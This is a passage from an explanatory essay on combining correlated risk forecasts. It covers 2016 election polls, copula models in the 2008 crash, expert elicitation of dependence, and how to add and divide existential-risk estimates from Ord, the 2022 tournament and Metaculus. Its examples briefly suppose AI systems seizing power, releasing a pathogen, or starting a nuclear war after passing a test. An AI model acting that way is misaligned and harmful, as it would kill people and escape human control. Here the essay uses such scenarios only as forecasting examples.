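### State polls in the 2016 election

The 2016 US presidential election is an example of correlated errors. On election day, Nate Silver's site FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 29% chance of winning, the Huffington Post about 2% and the Princeton Election Consortium about 1%. All three used much the same polls. Polling averages had Hillary Clinton ahead by roughly four or five points in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, but Trump won each state by less than one point.

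Much of the disagreement was about whether the polls in different states would be wrong in the same direction. Some forecasts treated the states' errors as roughly independent, so that a surprise in one state, such as Michigan, would probably be cancelled out by one elsewhere. But pollsters use similar methods everywhere, so errors in different states can have the same cause. In 2016, many state pollsters surveyed too many college graduates, who were more likely to support Clinton, and did not correct for it.

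As a simplified example, suppose the candidates are tied in the polls in Florida and North Carolina, Trump trails by four points in the other three states, and polling errors have a standard deviation of four points. His simplest path to victory is to keep the states where he leads and win Florida, North Carolina and at least one of the other three.

| Outcome | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.75 |
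|---|---|---|
| At least one of Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin | 40% | 27% |
| All three | 0.4% | 6.5% |
| Florida, North Carolina and at least one of the three | 10% | 23% |

Correlation lowers the chance of winning at least one of the three northern states, as it did with the five risks. But it more than doubles the chance of the whole path, because an error large enough for a win in Pennsylvania would very likely be large enough for a win in Florida too.

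Assuming independence doesn't fully explain the lowest forecasts, since it only brings the figure down to 10% here and they were far below that. The size of the error matters too. The Princeton model included an error common to all the states but assumed it would be very small. One election can't show that 29% was the right number, though it does count heavily against 1%.

### The Gaussian copula and the crash of 2008

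A mortgage-backed security is a claim on the payments from a large pool of home loans. Before 2008, banks bought such securities, bundled them into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and sold these in slices called tranches. The lowest tranche took the first losses, and the highest lost money only if a large share of the pool failed. The value of the highest tranche therefore depended almost entirely on whether many borrowers would default together.

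MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'*, trace the models that banks used for correlated defaults. The mathematician Oldrich Vasicek wrote the first one between 1987 and 1991. He saw that companies' defaults could not be independent, because their fortunes depend on common factors such as the state of the economy. In his model, a company defaults if the value of its assets falls too far, and the values for different companies follow correlated normal distributions.

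David X. Li, who had trained in actuarial science, later extended the approach to model when companies default, not just whether they do. He borrowed the copula from work on joint annuities, which keep paying until both spouses have died. Insurers had assumed the two deaths were independent, although people are more likely to die after losing a husband or wife. Allowing for this "broken heart" effect lowered the value of a joint annuity by about 5%.

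MacKenzie and Spears illustrate Vasicek's model with a large pool of loans that each have a 2% chance of default. The expected share of defaults is 2% whatever the correlation, but the chance of a disaster changes enormously. His formula gives these figures:

| Correlation between borrowers' assets | Chance that over 10% of the loans default | Chance that over 30% default |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4% | almost zero |
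| 0.3 | 3.7% | 0.16% |
| 0.6 | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| 0.9 | 4.1% | 2.3% |

At a correlation of 0.9, the pool begins to behave like a single loan, usually losing almost nothing and occasionally losing a great deal.

In *Recipe for Disaster*, the journalist Felix Salmon (2009) blamed Li's formula for the crash. He argued that it had become deeply entrenched because it made people so much money, and that they largely ignored warnings about its limits. The formula uses the Gaussian copula, which has no tail dependence, so readers could easily conclude that the wrong copula ruined the banks.

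MacKenzie and Spears's companion article, *'A device for being able to book P&L'* (2014), draws on 114 interviews. It reports that the specialists who used the copula most heavily, in the banks' derivatives departments, lost on the order of a billion dollars, but it takes a loss of $20 billion to $50 billion to bring down a global bank. Losses of that size came from CDOs made of mortgage-backed securities: $34 billion at Citigroup, $33 billion at the insurer AIG, $26 billion at Merrill Lynch and $22 billion at UBS. The buyers had mostly left the analysis of these CDOs to the credit rating agencies.

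The agencies used models from the Gaussian family, but their choice of correlation was a more serious mistake than their choice of model. They had little data on how mortgage-backed securities fail together. In November 2001 Standard & Poor's set the correlation between securities of the same type at 0.3, the same figure it used for companies in the same industry. Companies in one industry can fail for many separate reasons, but a mortgage-backed security pools thousands of households, so individual misfortunes largely average out and the main remaining risk is that house prices fall everywhere. The correlation between these securities should therefore be much higher than between companies. In the table above, raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.9 with the same copula makes defaults on more than 30% of the pool about fifteen times as likely.

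Some experts doubted the formula before the crisis. MacKenzie and Spears had interviewed eight modellers by then. Five gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula, and four of those were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it. If the model were right, one correlation would have fitted the prices of all the tranches of a CDO, but traders always needed a higher one for the top tranche. They kept the model because everyone else used it. Accountants would accept its prices, which let traders book the expected profit of a ten-year deal on the first day and collect a bonus on it.

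The model's structure was also a problem. During the crisis, the top tranches became so cheap that on some days no value of the correlation could reproduce their prices. The banks stopped assuming that lenders always recover 40% of a bad debt and let recoveries fall when the economy is weak. The original model had left out this second effect of the shared cause, which also makes defaults more likely.

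So the criticism of the formula is only partly right. A Gaussian copula with a realistic correlation would have shown most of the danger, while a t copula with a correlation of 0.3 and too low a default rate could still have been badly wrong. The Gaussian copula remained popular. A 2011 blog post, *The Formula That Killed Wall Street is Alive and Well*, quotes banking supervisors' finding that 83% of the banks that used copulas for operational risk (losses from causes such as fraud and system failures) used a Gaussian one.

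### Asking experts about dependence

Forecasters usually have no data on how often rare catastrophes occur together, so somebody has to estimate it by judgment. Werner and colleagues found 53 published case studies in which analysts had asked experts about dependence. About 60% of the models were Bayesian networks, and copulas were much less common. In more than a third of the studies, the authors did not explain how they had combined the answers of different experts.

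An analyst can ask about the dependence between two quantities, X and Y, in several ways. The most direct is to ask for the correlation coefficient. Another is to ask for the probability that X is above its median, given that Y is above its own. An answer of 50% means independence, and under a Gaussian copula, 67% corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. The analyst can also ask for the probability that both are extreme, or offer a verbal scale from "very strong negative" to "very strong positive".

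People find questions about conditional and joint probabilities hardest. In an experiment by Clemen, Fischer and Winkler that Werner and colleagues describe, MBA students judged pairs such as height and weight or the prices of two shares. Asking for conditional probabilities ranked fourth of six methods for accuracy and among the worst for coherence. Asking for joint probabilities was the least accurate method. Verbal scales and asking directly for a correlation both did better on accuracy and coherence, although some statisticians had dismissed asking for a correlation as hopeless.

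This result is a problem for scenario trees, which consist of conditional probabilities. It may not apply to catastrophes, because nobody has seen as many of them as students have seen tall and heavy people. Most tests of estimating correlations directly used simple pairs like height and weight. Other studies have also produced conflicting results. When 14 experts judged air pollution in Alabama, the three most accurate had estimated correlations directly, but the group that gave conditional probabilities did better on average. The two groups used different versions of the model, which may explain the difference.

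Words have their own traps. A method for estimating human error, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published in 1983, turns a verbal rating into a conditional probability with the formula

P(B|A) = (1 + K × P(B)) / (K + 1),

where K is 19 for low dependence, 6 for medium, 1 for high and 0 for complete. If each of two mistakes has a probability of one in 1,000, the ratings mean the following.

| Rated dependence | Chance of the second mistake, given the first | Chance of both |
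|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Low | 5.1% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Medium | 14% | 1 in 7,000 |
| High | 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Complete | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

Even "low" dependence makes the double mistake about fifty times as likely as it would be under independence, so someone who ignores it because of the label would make most of the error that the method is meant to prevent. The beta of 0.1 in the reactor example falls between low and medium.

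The most encouraging recent test comes from flood forecasting. Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Expert Elicitation of Dependence Between River Tributaries Using Nonparametric Bayesian Networks*, asked seven experts how the peak flows of ten tributaries of the river Meuse vary together. Each expert drew a network on a computer and put correlations on its arrows. The experts needed less than half an hour. The software filled in the remaining correlations and kept them all consistent. For example, if A moves perfectly with B, and B with C, then A must move perfectly with C. People who fill in a whole table of correlations by hand easily break rules of this kind.

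The researchers compared the answers with 106 recorded floods on nine of the tributaries. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the seven experts scored between 0.17 and 0.44, all above 0.15, the score that only 5% of randomly drawn networks reached. When the same people estimated the size of extreme flows on single tributaries, only two passed the corresponding test. Performance on one task was a poor guide to performance on the other. For example, the expert who did worst on single flows had the second-best score for dependence. A plain average of the seven sets of correlations scored 0.44, about as well as the best individual.

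The comparison between the two tasks isn't quite fair, because they had different scoring rules and because beating random networks is easy for people who know that neighbouring rivers get the same rain. The experts could also picture the shared cause clearly. Because the network used Gaussian copulas, Rongen and colleagues did not ask whether the tributaries are more closely linked in the worst floods than in ordinary ones.

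Philipp Arbenz and Davide Canestraro developed a way to ask about extremes, which Werner and colleagues also describe. The expert lists the possible causes of an extremely bad outcome in X and says how likely each is to be present, given that outcome. Then the expert estimates how likely each cause is to produce an extremely bad outcome in Y. For example, X might be a global harvest failure and Y a collapse of world trade, with these made-up numbers:

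| Cause of the harvest failure | Probability, given the harvest failure | Chance that this cause makes trade collapse | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major war | 30% | 60% | 18% |
| Volcanic eruption | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Drought | 50% | 10% | 5% |

The sum, 29%, is an estimate of the chance that trade collapses if harvests fail. The calculation applies the law of total probability again, with the shared causes as the branches. Actuaries who tried the method found it easy. The method works only if the causes don't overlap and the harvest failure does not itself damage trade. If the harvest failure does damage trade, the expert should raise the figures in the third column, because a drought that has already ruined the world's harvests is more dangerous to trade than a drought in general.

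## Adding branches without counting overlapping risks twice

A forecaster with separate probabilities for nuclear war, pandemics and AI usually wants a total as well. Simply adding the three would count every future with two of these catastrophes twice. For two events, the identity in the last section solves the problem by subtracting the overlap, P(A and B), once. For three events it becomes

P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(A and B) − P(A and C) − P(B and C) + P(A and B and C).

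A future with all three events is counted three times in the single probabilities and three times in the pairs. Subtracting the pairs therefore removes it, and the last term, the probability of all three events, adds it back once. Mathematicians call this rule inclusion-exclusion. It extends to any number of events, but ten risks have 1,013 combinations of two or more, and nobody has good estimates for that many.

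### Bounds on the total

A forecaster who knows nothing about the overlaps can still put limits on the total probability. It can't be smaller than the largest single probability, and it equals that probability if the other catastrophes happen only in futures where the most likely one happens too. It can't be larger than the sum of the probabilities (or 100%, if the sum is more than that), and it equals the sum if no two catastrophes ever happen together.

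| Separate risks | Lowest possible total | Total if independent | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, 2% and 1% | 3% | 5.9% | 6% |
| 40%, 30% and 20% | 40% | 66.4% | 90% |

If the small risks (3%, 2% and 1%) are independent, the overlaps between pairs are 0.06%, 0.03% and 0.02%, so the total is 6% − 0.11% + 0.0006%. For the large risks (40%, 30% and 20%), it is 90% − 26% + 2.4%. A quicker way is to multiply the chances that each catastrophe does *not* happen and subtract the result from 100%: 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 66.4%.

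Adding small independent risks overstates the total by about a tenth of a percentage point, which is far less than the uncertainty in any of the estimates. For independent risks, the error is never more than half the square of their sum, which is 0.18 points for a sum of 6% and about 40 points for a sum of 90%. The sum therefore has to be small, not just each risk. In the earlier example of a hundred years with a 1% risk each, the sum is 100% but the total risk is 63%.

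Strong dependence can matter even when the sum is small. If the 2% and 1% catastrophes happen only as consequences of the 3% one, the total is 3%, half the sum of 6%. In the last section's example of five risks with a shared cause, the sum was 24% and the true total was 17%.

The bounds are most useful when one risk dominates. *Is it so much to ask*, a post on the EA Forum, gives rough personal estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100: 50% from AI, 3% from unknown risks and just under 2% from five other causes together. The total must be between 50% and 55%, however the causes are related, so there is little point in working out the overlaps.

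### One event with two causes

The same catastrophe can fit two branches. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts estimated the probability that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. In a separate question, they estimated the same probability for "incidents involving nuclear weapons". A nuclear war started by an AI system could count under both questions.

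Some participants had such events in mind. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI forecasts with the Institute, found that teams thought AI might cause a catastrophe through nuclear or biological weapons, among other ways. One team imagined a military computer virus that passes a test of its ability to start a nuclear war and then starts a real one.

An event can also be missed because no question clearly covers it. The tournament's biology experts gave much higher probabilities than the superforecasters for a devastating engineered pathogen, but the two groups gave fairly similar answers about particular routes such as laboratory leaks and bioweapons. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, suggests that the experts may have been thinking of routes that the tournament didn't ask about, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. The tournament asked about attacks by states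 and by "non-state actors", but it wasn't clear whether an AI system would count as either.

A tree needs a rule that assigns each event to exactly one branch. McCaslin and colleagues' definition assigns some deliberate pandemics to AI, so a forecaster who uses it has to leave those out of the pandemic branch. When the cause might remain unknown, a forecaster can split the event between branches instead. For its question on laboratory leaks, the tournament planned to ask a panel for the probability that each deadly pathogen had escaped from a laboratory. If the panel said 30%, the outbreak would count as 0.3 of a leak, leaving 0.7 for other origins.

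### Risk factors

A risk factor is a condition that raises the probability of catastrophe indirectly, by increasing other risks. A great-power war, for example, might lead to the use of nuclear weapons, interrupt the response to a pandemic or push governments to deploy unsafe AI systems. The made-up figures below divide the catastrophes in the earlier war example among three direct causes, which for simplicity never occur together.

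| Direct cause | Probability given war | Probability without war | Overall, with a 10% chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 3% | 0.1% | 0.39% |
| Pandemic | 1% | 0.2% | 0.28% |
| AI | 1% | 0.2% | 0.28% |
| Total | 5% | 0.5% | 0.95% |

The last column already includes the danger from war. If a forecaster adds a separate branch for "great-power war", with the 0.5% chance that a war happens and ends in catastrophe, the total rises to 1.45%, about one and a half times the true figure. War needs its own branch only for catastrophes it would cause by routes not in the table. The opposite mistake is to estimate each direct cause for a peaceful world and leave war out, which gives 0.5% and misses almost half the risk.

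People rarely say whether an estimate such as "the risk from pandemics is 0.2%" is a forecast for a world at peace or an average over all futures. The safest way to include a risk factor is to make it the first split in the tree and estimate the direct causes separately on each side, as in the table.

Removing the war would lower the total risk from 0.95% to 0.5%, if the war causes the difference. This reduction of 0.45 percentage points measures the war's importance as a risk factor, but it is already included in the 0.95%.

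### Overlapping endpoints

People who give their "p(doom)" often mean different outcomes. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean literal human extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation. Someone who adds the probabilities of these two outcomes will count extinction twice, because extinction would also end civilisation. If extinction has a probability of 2% and permanent collapse, with or without extinction, has a probability of 3%, the probability of either is 3%, not 5%.

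Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, avoid this by joining the endpoints before assigning any probabilities. They distinguish three: human extinction, irreversible collapse, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose any real influence over the future. They then define a single event E, which happens if at least one of the three does. Finally, they split E according to whether there is first a civilisation-scale catastrophe, C:

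P(E) = P(C) × P(E|C) + P(E and not C).

The two terms can't overlap, because C either happens or doesn't. The second covers futures without a sudden disaster in which people gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they can't take them back. Leaving it out means assuming that such futures are impossible.

Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers, but a made-up example shows why they join the endpoints first. Suppose that C has a 10% chance of happening and that, after it, humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding extinction, an 85% chance of avoiding permanent collapse and an 80% chance of avoiding permanent disempowerment. Multiplying the last three gives a 61% chance of avoiding all three outcomes, and so a 3.9% risk of at least one of them through C. But extinction also ends civilisation, and permanent collapse might always bring disempowerment. In that case the chance of avoiding all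 three is 80%, and the risk is 2%. Adding an assumed 1% for gradual disempowerment brings the total to 3%.

The same formula helps compare safety measures. Suppose that better emergency planning halves the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 5%, mostly by preventing disasters from which humanity would have recovered. The remaining catastrophes are worse on average, so P(E|C) might rise from 20% to 30%. The risk of E by way of a catastrophe still falls from 2% to 1.5%, even though the planning would seem to have failed if we looked only at P(E|C).

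Sienicki and Sienicki discuss misaligned AI, misuse, careless organisations and competition between developers as separate pathways, but point out that one catastrophe could involve several of them. For example, competition might weaken a company's safeguards and so make misuse easier. They therefore don't add the pathways up.

### Making the branches exclusive

A forecaster can avoid estimating overlaps for every combination by building the branches so that they can't overlap:

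1. Define one outcome, with a date and a threshold.
2. List the causes in some order, and give the first cause, A, every case in which it plays a part.
3. Give the next cause, B, only the cases without A, and give C only the cases without either.
4. Add a catch-all branch for everything else, which people tend to neglect.
5. Add up the branches. Check that the total is at least as large as the largest of the original probabilities and no larger than all of them plus the catch-all.
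6. Estimate the total directly as well, preferably before seeing the sum, and look for a reason if the two are far apart.

In symbols, the three named branches are

P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B and not A) + P(C and neither A nor B).

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance by 2100 of a catastrophe involving AI at 4%, one involving nuclear weapons at 3% and a deadly pandemic at 2%. The forecaster also thinks that a third of the nuclear cases involve AI, and that half of the pandemic cases involve AI or follow a nuclear war.

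| Cause | Original estimate | Already counted above | Exclusive branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4% | none | 4% |
| Nuclear weapons, without AI | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Pandemic, without either | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Anything else | 0.5% | none | 0.5% |
| Total | 9.5% | 2% | 7.5% |

If the three named risks were independent, the overlap would be less than 0.3 percentage points instead of 2. The order of the causes doesn't affect the total, but it changes the size of each branch. If pandemics came first, for example, their branch would be the full 2%.

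Multiplying along the branches gives the same answer if each probability is conditional on the earlier causes not having happened. For nuclear weapons, this is the chance of a nuclear catastrophe given no AI catastrophe, which is 2% / 96%, or about 2.1%. Using the original 3% would count most of the overlap twice.

### Ord's one in six

The best-known table of existential risks, from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), covers the next hundred years. Ord counts extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia as one outcome, "existential catastrophe", which avoids adding overlapping endpoints. The EA Forum's entry *Total existential risk* explains that comparing these risks by probability alone assumes that the three outcomes are about equally bad.

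| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI that is not aligned with human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All natural risks, such as asteroids | 1 in 10,000 |

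The sum is 19.0%, and the total would be 17.8% if the risks were independent. Ord's own total is one in six, or 16.7%, which lies within the bounds of 10% and 19%. It is slightly below the figure for independent risks. This could be because the risks tend to occur together, or because of rounding, since 17.8% is about 1 in 5.6.

Ord says that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If all of them were wrong in the same direction, the total under independence could be anywhere from about 6% to 47%, a range so wide that the two-percentage-point difference between the sum and Ord's total hardly matters.

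A more serious question is which catastrophes belong in the row for AI. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* lists several that might: an AI system that seizes power, one that makes a disastrous mistake, one that obeys a malicious owner, and one that destabilises nuclear strategy without having any goals. Ord mostly discusses the seizure of power but mentions some of the others as additional threats. If the AI and nuclear rows both include a nuclear war that AI helped to start, the table counts it twice, but this adds at most one in 1,000 to the total because the whole nuclear row is no larger than that. Leaving misuse of AI out of every row could cause a much larger error, since the post suggests that misuse may be a substantial risk.

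### Totals in the 2022 tournament

The tournament allows a better test because participants forecast the total risk as well as the risk from each main cause. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, did little to bring the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts closer together. The tournament defined "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years and "extinction" as a population below 5,000. The table combines medians from Hadshar and Williams and from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* with the totals in its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

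| Median forecast for 2100 | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Sum of these causes | 7.9% | 23.9% | 0.47% | 4.6% |
| Separate forecast of the total | 9.05% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

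Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural disasters would add only 0.05 points to the superforecasters' sum for catastrophe and 0.004 points to their sum for extinction.

Only the experts' total for catastrophe is below the sum. At 20%, it is also below the 22% that independence would imply, so it fits with some overlap between the causes. In the other three columns the total is above the sum, and the superforecasters' total for extinction is more than twice the sum. Double counting can't explain this, since it would make the sum too high. The extinction branches also overlap only where one extinction has two causes, because humanity can go extinct only once.

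One reason is that medians need not add up, even if everyone's forecasts are coherent. Suppose three forecasters each worry about a different risk.

| Forecaster | AI | Nuclear weapons | Pandemics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about AI | 5% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5.2% |
| Worried about nuclear weapons | 0.1% | 5% | 0.1% | 5.2% |
| Worried about pandemics | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 5.2% |
| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5.2% |

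The medians for the three causes sum to 0.3%, although all three forecasters put the total at 5.2%. Summing medians can also overstate the total. If each forecaster gave 5% to two of the risks and 0% to the third, and each left out a different risk, the medians would sum to 15%, but every forecaster's total would be 10%. Means don't have this problem as long as the same people answer every question and each person's total equals the sum of the probabilities they gave to the individual risks.

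This effect is probably weaker in the tournament than in the example. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. If everyone had the same rank on every question, the same person would give the median forecast each time, so the medians would add up as that person's forecasts do.

The experts' columns also combine the opinions of at least three small groups, so the figures in them needn't add up to anyone's view of the total. About 30 AI experts supplied the figures for AI, 13 nuclear experts those for nuclear weapons, and seven biology experts those for pathogens. The pathogen figures come from a separate survey because the funders worried that a discussion might spread dangerous ideas.

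The superforecasters' figures are harder to explain in this way, because most of them answered all the questions. They may have expected danger from causes that the tournament didn't list. Taken literally, their extinction forecasts leave 0.53 percentage points for such causes, more than they gave AI. As a share of the total, the gap is wider for 2050. They put the total risk of extinction by then at 0.3%, but their figures for AI, nuclear weapons and natural disasters sum to 0.04%. Adding the whole pathogen risk up to 2100 raises the sum to only about 0.05%, less than a fifth of the total.

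The superforecasters may have found it hard to give a very small probability to a question as broad as "will humanity go extinct?" They had spent months on these questions, so it seems unlikely that they thought most of the danger came from something nobody had asked about. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. Until they do, it is better to treat the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk as a range from about 0.5% to 1% than as either number alone.

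The Institute did add probabilities in one case, because it had no direct question on catastrophes from pathogens of every kind. It summed 0.8% for engineered pathogens and 1% for natural ones to get 1.8%. This counts the chance of both happening by 2100 twice, but if the two are independent, correcting for that lowers the total by less than 0.01 percentage points. The correction is larger for less extreme events. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) quotes the experts' median probabilities for pathogens that kill more than 1% of humanity as 10.25% for an engineered one and 8.14% for a natural one. These sum to 18.4%, but the combined probability is 17.6% if the risks are independent and could be as low as 10.25% if they are closely linked.

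### Metaculus

Forecasts on Metaculus have a similar problem. The blog post *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (2022) collected the site's figures for catastrophes that kill at least 10% of humanity by 2100, with rows for named causes and "other risks". It describes independence as probably the wrong assumption, since one catastrophe could make another worse. A reader commenting on the post mentioned a sum of 14%. In late 2024, Metaculus users put the chance of any such fall in population at 30%.

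The dates differ, so some of the gap may reflect changes of opinion. But a list with a row for "other risks" covers everything, so a coherent forecaster's total can't be higher than the sum of its rows. The reader attributed the gap to different people answering each question. Another comment pointed out that the causes aren't mutually exclusive, because a nuclear war in 2030 and an engineered pandemic in 2060 would both count. Asking about the *first* catastrophe by 2100 would solve that problem, since only one can come first.

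Other apparent contradictions come from comparing different outcomes. *Is it so much to ask* reports that Metaculus users gave extinction by 2100 a 0.3% chance, while another set of questions implied a 12.2% chance that the population would fall by more than 95%. (Metaculus's weighted average of its forecasters gave 3.7%.) A 95% fall would leave about 400 million people alive, so both figures can be right, although the paper treats them as contradictory. They are coherent if extinction follows in about 2% of such cases, or 8% with the lower estimate.

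The same author describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers that contains a real contradiction. One question was about the probability that advances in AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, and another was about the probability that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcomes. The second is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, but the answers to the second question were higher.

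### Arguments from many routes to disaster

Some people see the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy in arguments that there are many routes to disaster. If somebody lists twenty independent routes and gives each a 5% probability, the probability of disaster by at least one route is 64%. If the correct figure for each is 1%, the total should be 18%. As with stages, people are reluctant to give probabilities close to zero, and here that reluctance makes the total too high.

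The criticism is correct only if the probabilities of the individual routes are overestimated or the routes overlap more than the calculation allows. If each of the twenty independent routes does have a 5% chance of leading to disaster, disaster is more likely than not. Having many routes also matters for prevention. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that blocking one route lowers the risk from that route, but that we can't draw conclusions about the total risk without checking the alternatives.

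People who argue that things could go wrong in many ways seldom write out the sum of the probabilities. Readers have to guess the total, and critics have no individual estimates to check. Listing each route with its probability would help both sides.

The list would also show whether the routes share a stage. Suppose all twenty require a kind of AI system that has only a 20% chance of being built by the date in question. The total probability of disaster then can't exceed 20%, however many routes there are. If each route has a 5% chance overall, it has a 25% chance if the system is built. If the routes are independent once the system exists, disaster is almost certain in that case, and the total is 19.9%. Treating the 5% figures as independent gives 64%, more than three times too high, even though each figure is correct.

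## Dividing the total among causes

A forecaster can get the total right and still not know how much of it to attribute to each cause. Suppose risk A has a 90% chance of causing human extinction in the next 50 years. If it doesn't, risk B has a 90% chance of doing so in the 50 years after that. The total is 90% + 10% × 90%, or 99%. A could account for 90 of those percentage points, half of them or 9, depending on the rule for dividing them.

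### Four rules

- First to occur: every future that ends in extinction counts toward the catastrophe that comes first.
- Proximate cause: every such future counts toward the cause nearest to the outcome in the chain of events.
- Removal: a cause's share is the amount by which the total would fall without it, with all the other causes still in place.
- Shapley value: take the causes away one at a time until none remains, and note how much the total falls at each step. A cause's share is its average fall over all possible orders. The rule comes from game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it for dividing a group's winnings among its members.

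| Rule | Share of A | Share of B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to occur | 90 | 9 | 99 |
| Proximate cause | 90 | 9 | 99 |
| Removal | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Shapley value | 49.5 | 49.5 | 99 |

The first two rows agree because each extinction in this example has only one cause. Under the removal rule, taking A away leaves B with its 90% chance, so the total falls only from 99% to 90%. Taking B away has the same effect. The two 9-point shares leave 81 points unassigned, which is the chance (90% × 90%) that A would strike and that B would have struck if A hadn't, so removing only one of them would not prevent extinction.

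The Shapley value splits the 81 points equally. Removing A first lowers the total by 9 points, and removing it after B lowers the total by 90, which averages to 49.5. For n causes, let v(S) be the total probability when only the causes in the group S exist. The share of cause i is

Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every group S that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of causes in it. With ten causes, a forecaster would need the total for 1,023 different groups.

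The right rule depends on the question. Someone who wants to predict what will actually kill humanity needs the first-to-occur shares. Someone who can eliminate one risk, and expects the others to stay as they are, needs the removal shares. The Shapley value treats the causes even-handedly and adds up to the total, but it predicts neither thing. A project that eliminated A alone would lower the total by 9 points, not 49.5. (It would also give humanity another 50 years in most futures, a benefit that no division of the 99% captures.)

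The choice of method matters much less for smaller, independent risks. Ord gives unaligned AI a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. If the risks in his table are independent, removing AI would lower the total by 9.1 percentage points. AI's first-to-occur share is between 9.1 and 10 points, depending on when the catastrophes would occur, and its Shapley value is in the same range.

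### Competing risks in medicine

Doctors have a similar problem when they estimate how dangerous a slow-growing cancer is to elderly patients, many of whom will die of something else first. Statisticians call such causes of death competing risks. Suppose that 40% of a group die of heart disease within five years, and that 30% of the survivors die of cancer in the next five. A patient's chance of dying of cancer is then 60% × 30%, or 18%. Without heart disease it would be 30%, provided that the patients who died of heart disease were as prone to cancer as the survivors.

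A patient deciding whether to have an operation needs the 18%, while a researcher comparing the cancer with other cancers may prefer the 30%, which doesn't depend on how common heart disease is. For risk B, the corresponding figures are 9% and 90%, so eliminating A would raise B's actual probability tenfold without making B itself any more dangerous.

The assumption about the patients who died early matters for catastrophes too. B's 90% applies to futures in which A didn't happen, and B's probability may be different in futures where A would have happened but somebody prevented it. If A mostly strikes badly governed worlds, for example, B might be certain to follow in the worlds where A was prevented. Removing A would then leave the total at 99%. If B had only a 50% chance in those worlds, removing A would lower the total to 54%. The tree is the same in both cases, so calculating a removal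 share always requires an estimate that the tree doesn't contain. Medical records have the same gap, because they show what each patient died of but not what would have killed that patient later.

### Forecasts that assume no earlier catastrophe

A forecast for one cause can mean either the chance that it will actually cause extinction or the chance that it would if no other catastrophe came first. Adding up the actual chances gives the correct total, as long as each extinction is counted under only one cause. Chances that assume no earlier catastrophe don't sum to that total, and mixing the two kinds in one list creates an error that is hard to notice.

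Suppose two independent risks have chances of 50% and 30% over a century, each on the assumption that the other doesn't strike first. The total is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7, or 65%. To find the actual chances, a forecaster also has to know when the risks are likely to strike. If each has a constant rate, h = −ln(1 − p), where p is its chance over the century, then

actual chance of risk 1 = total × h<sub>1</sub> / (h<sub>1</sub> + h<sub>2</sub>).

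This gives 43% and 22%. Someone who added the 43% from one source to the 30% from another would get 73%, eight points too high.

The 2022 tournament asked for actual chances. Karger told 80,000 Hours that the extinction questions were about how likely each domain was to be responsible for extinction by various dates. A nuclear war in 2080 can't be responsible if AI killed everyone in 2050. But people imagining a nuclear war in 2080 will probably picture a world that has survived until then, and may mistakenly give the probability conditional on that survival.

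This confusion would hardly matter for most participants. The experts' median for extinction from AI was 3%, so it could change their forecasts for other causes by only about 3% of their value, for example from 0.55% to 0.53%. But for someone who gives AI a 50% chance of causing extinction by 2050, the actual chance of extinction from any later cause is half the conditional chance. Question writers can avoid the problem by asking either "Will nuclear war be the first thing to cause extinction by 2100?" or "If nothing else causes extinction first, will nuclear war do so by 2100?"

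### A war that starts with an AI error

The rules give different answers even for small risks when a catastrophe requires several causes. Suppose the only danger humanity faces is a 1% chance that an AI warning system falsely reports an attack, a government responds with nuclear weapons, and the war ends in extinction.

| Rule | AI | Nuclear weapons | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to occur | no answer, since there is only one catastrophe | no answer | – |
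| Proximate cause, in the sense of the nearest cause | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Removal | 1 | 1 | 2 |
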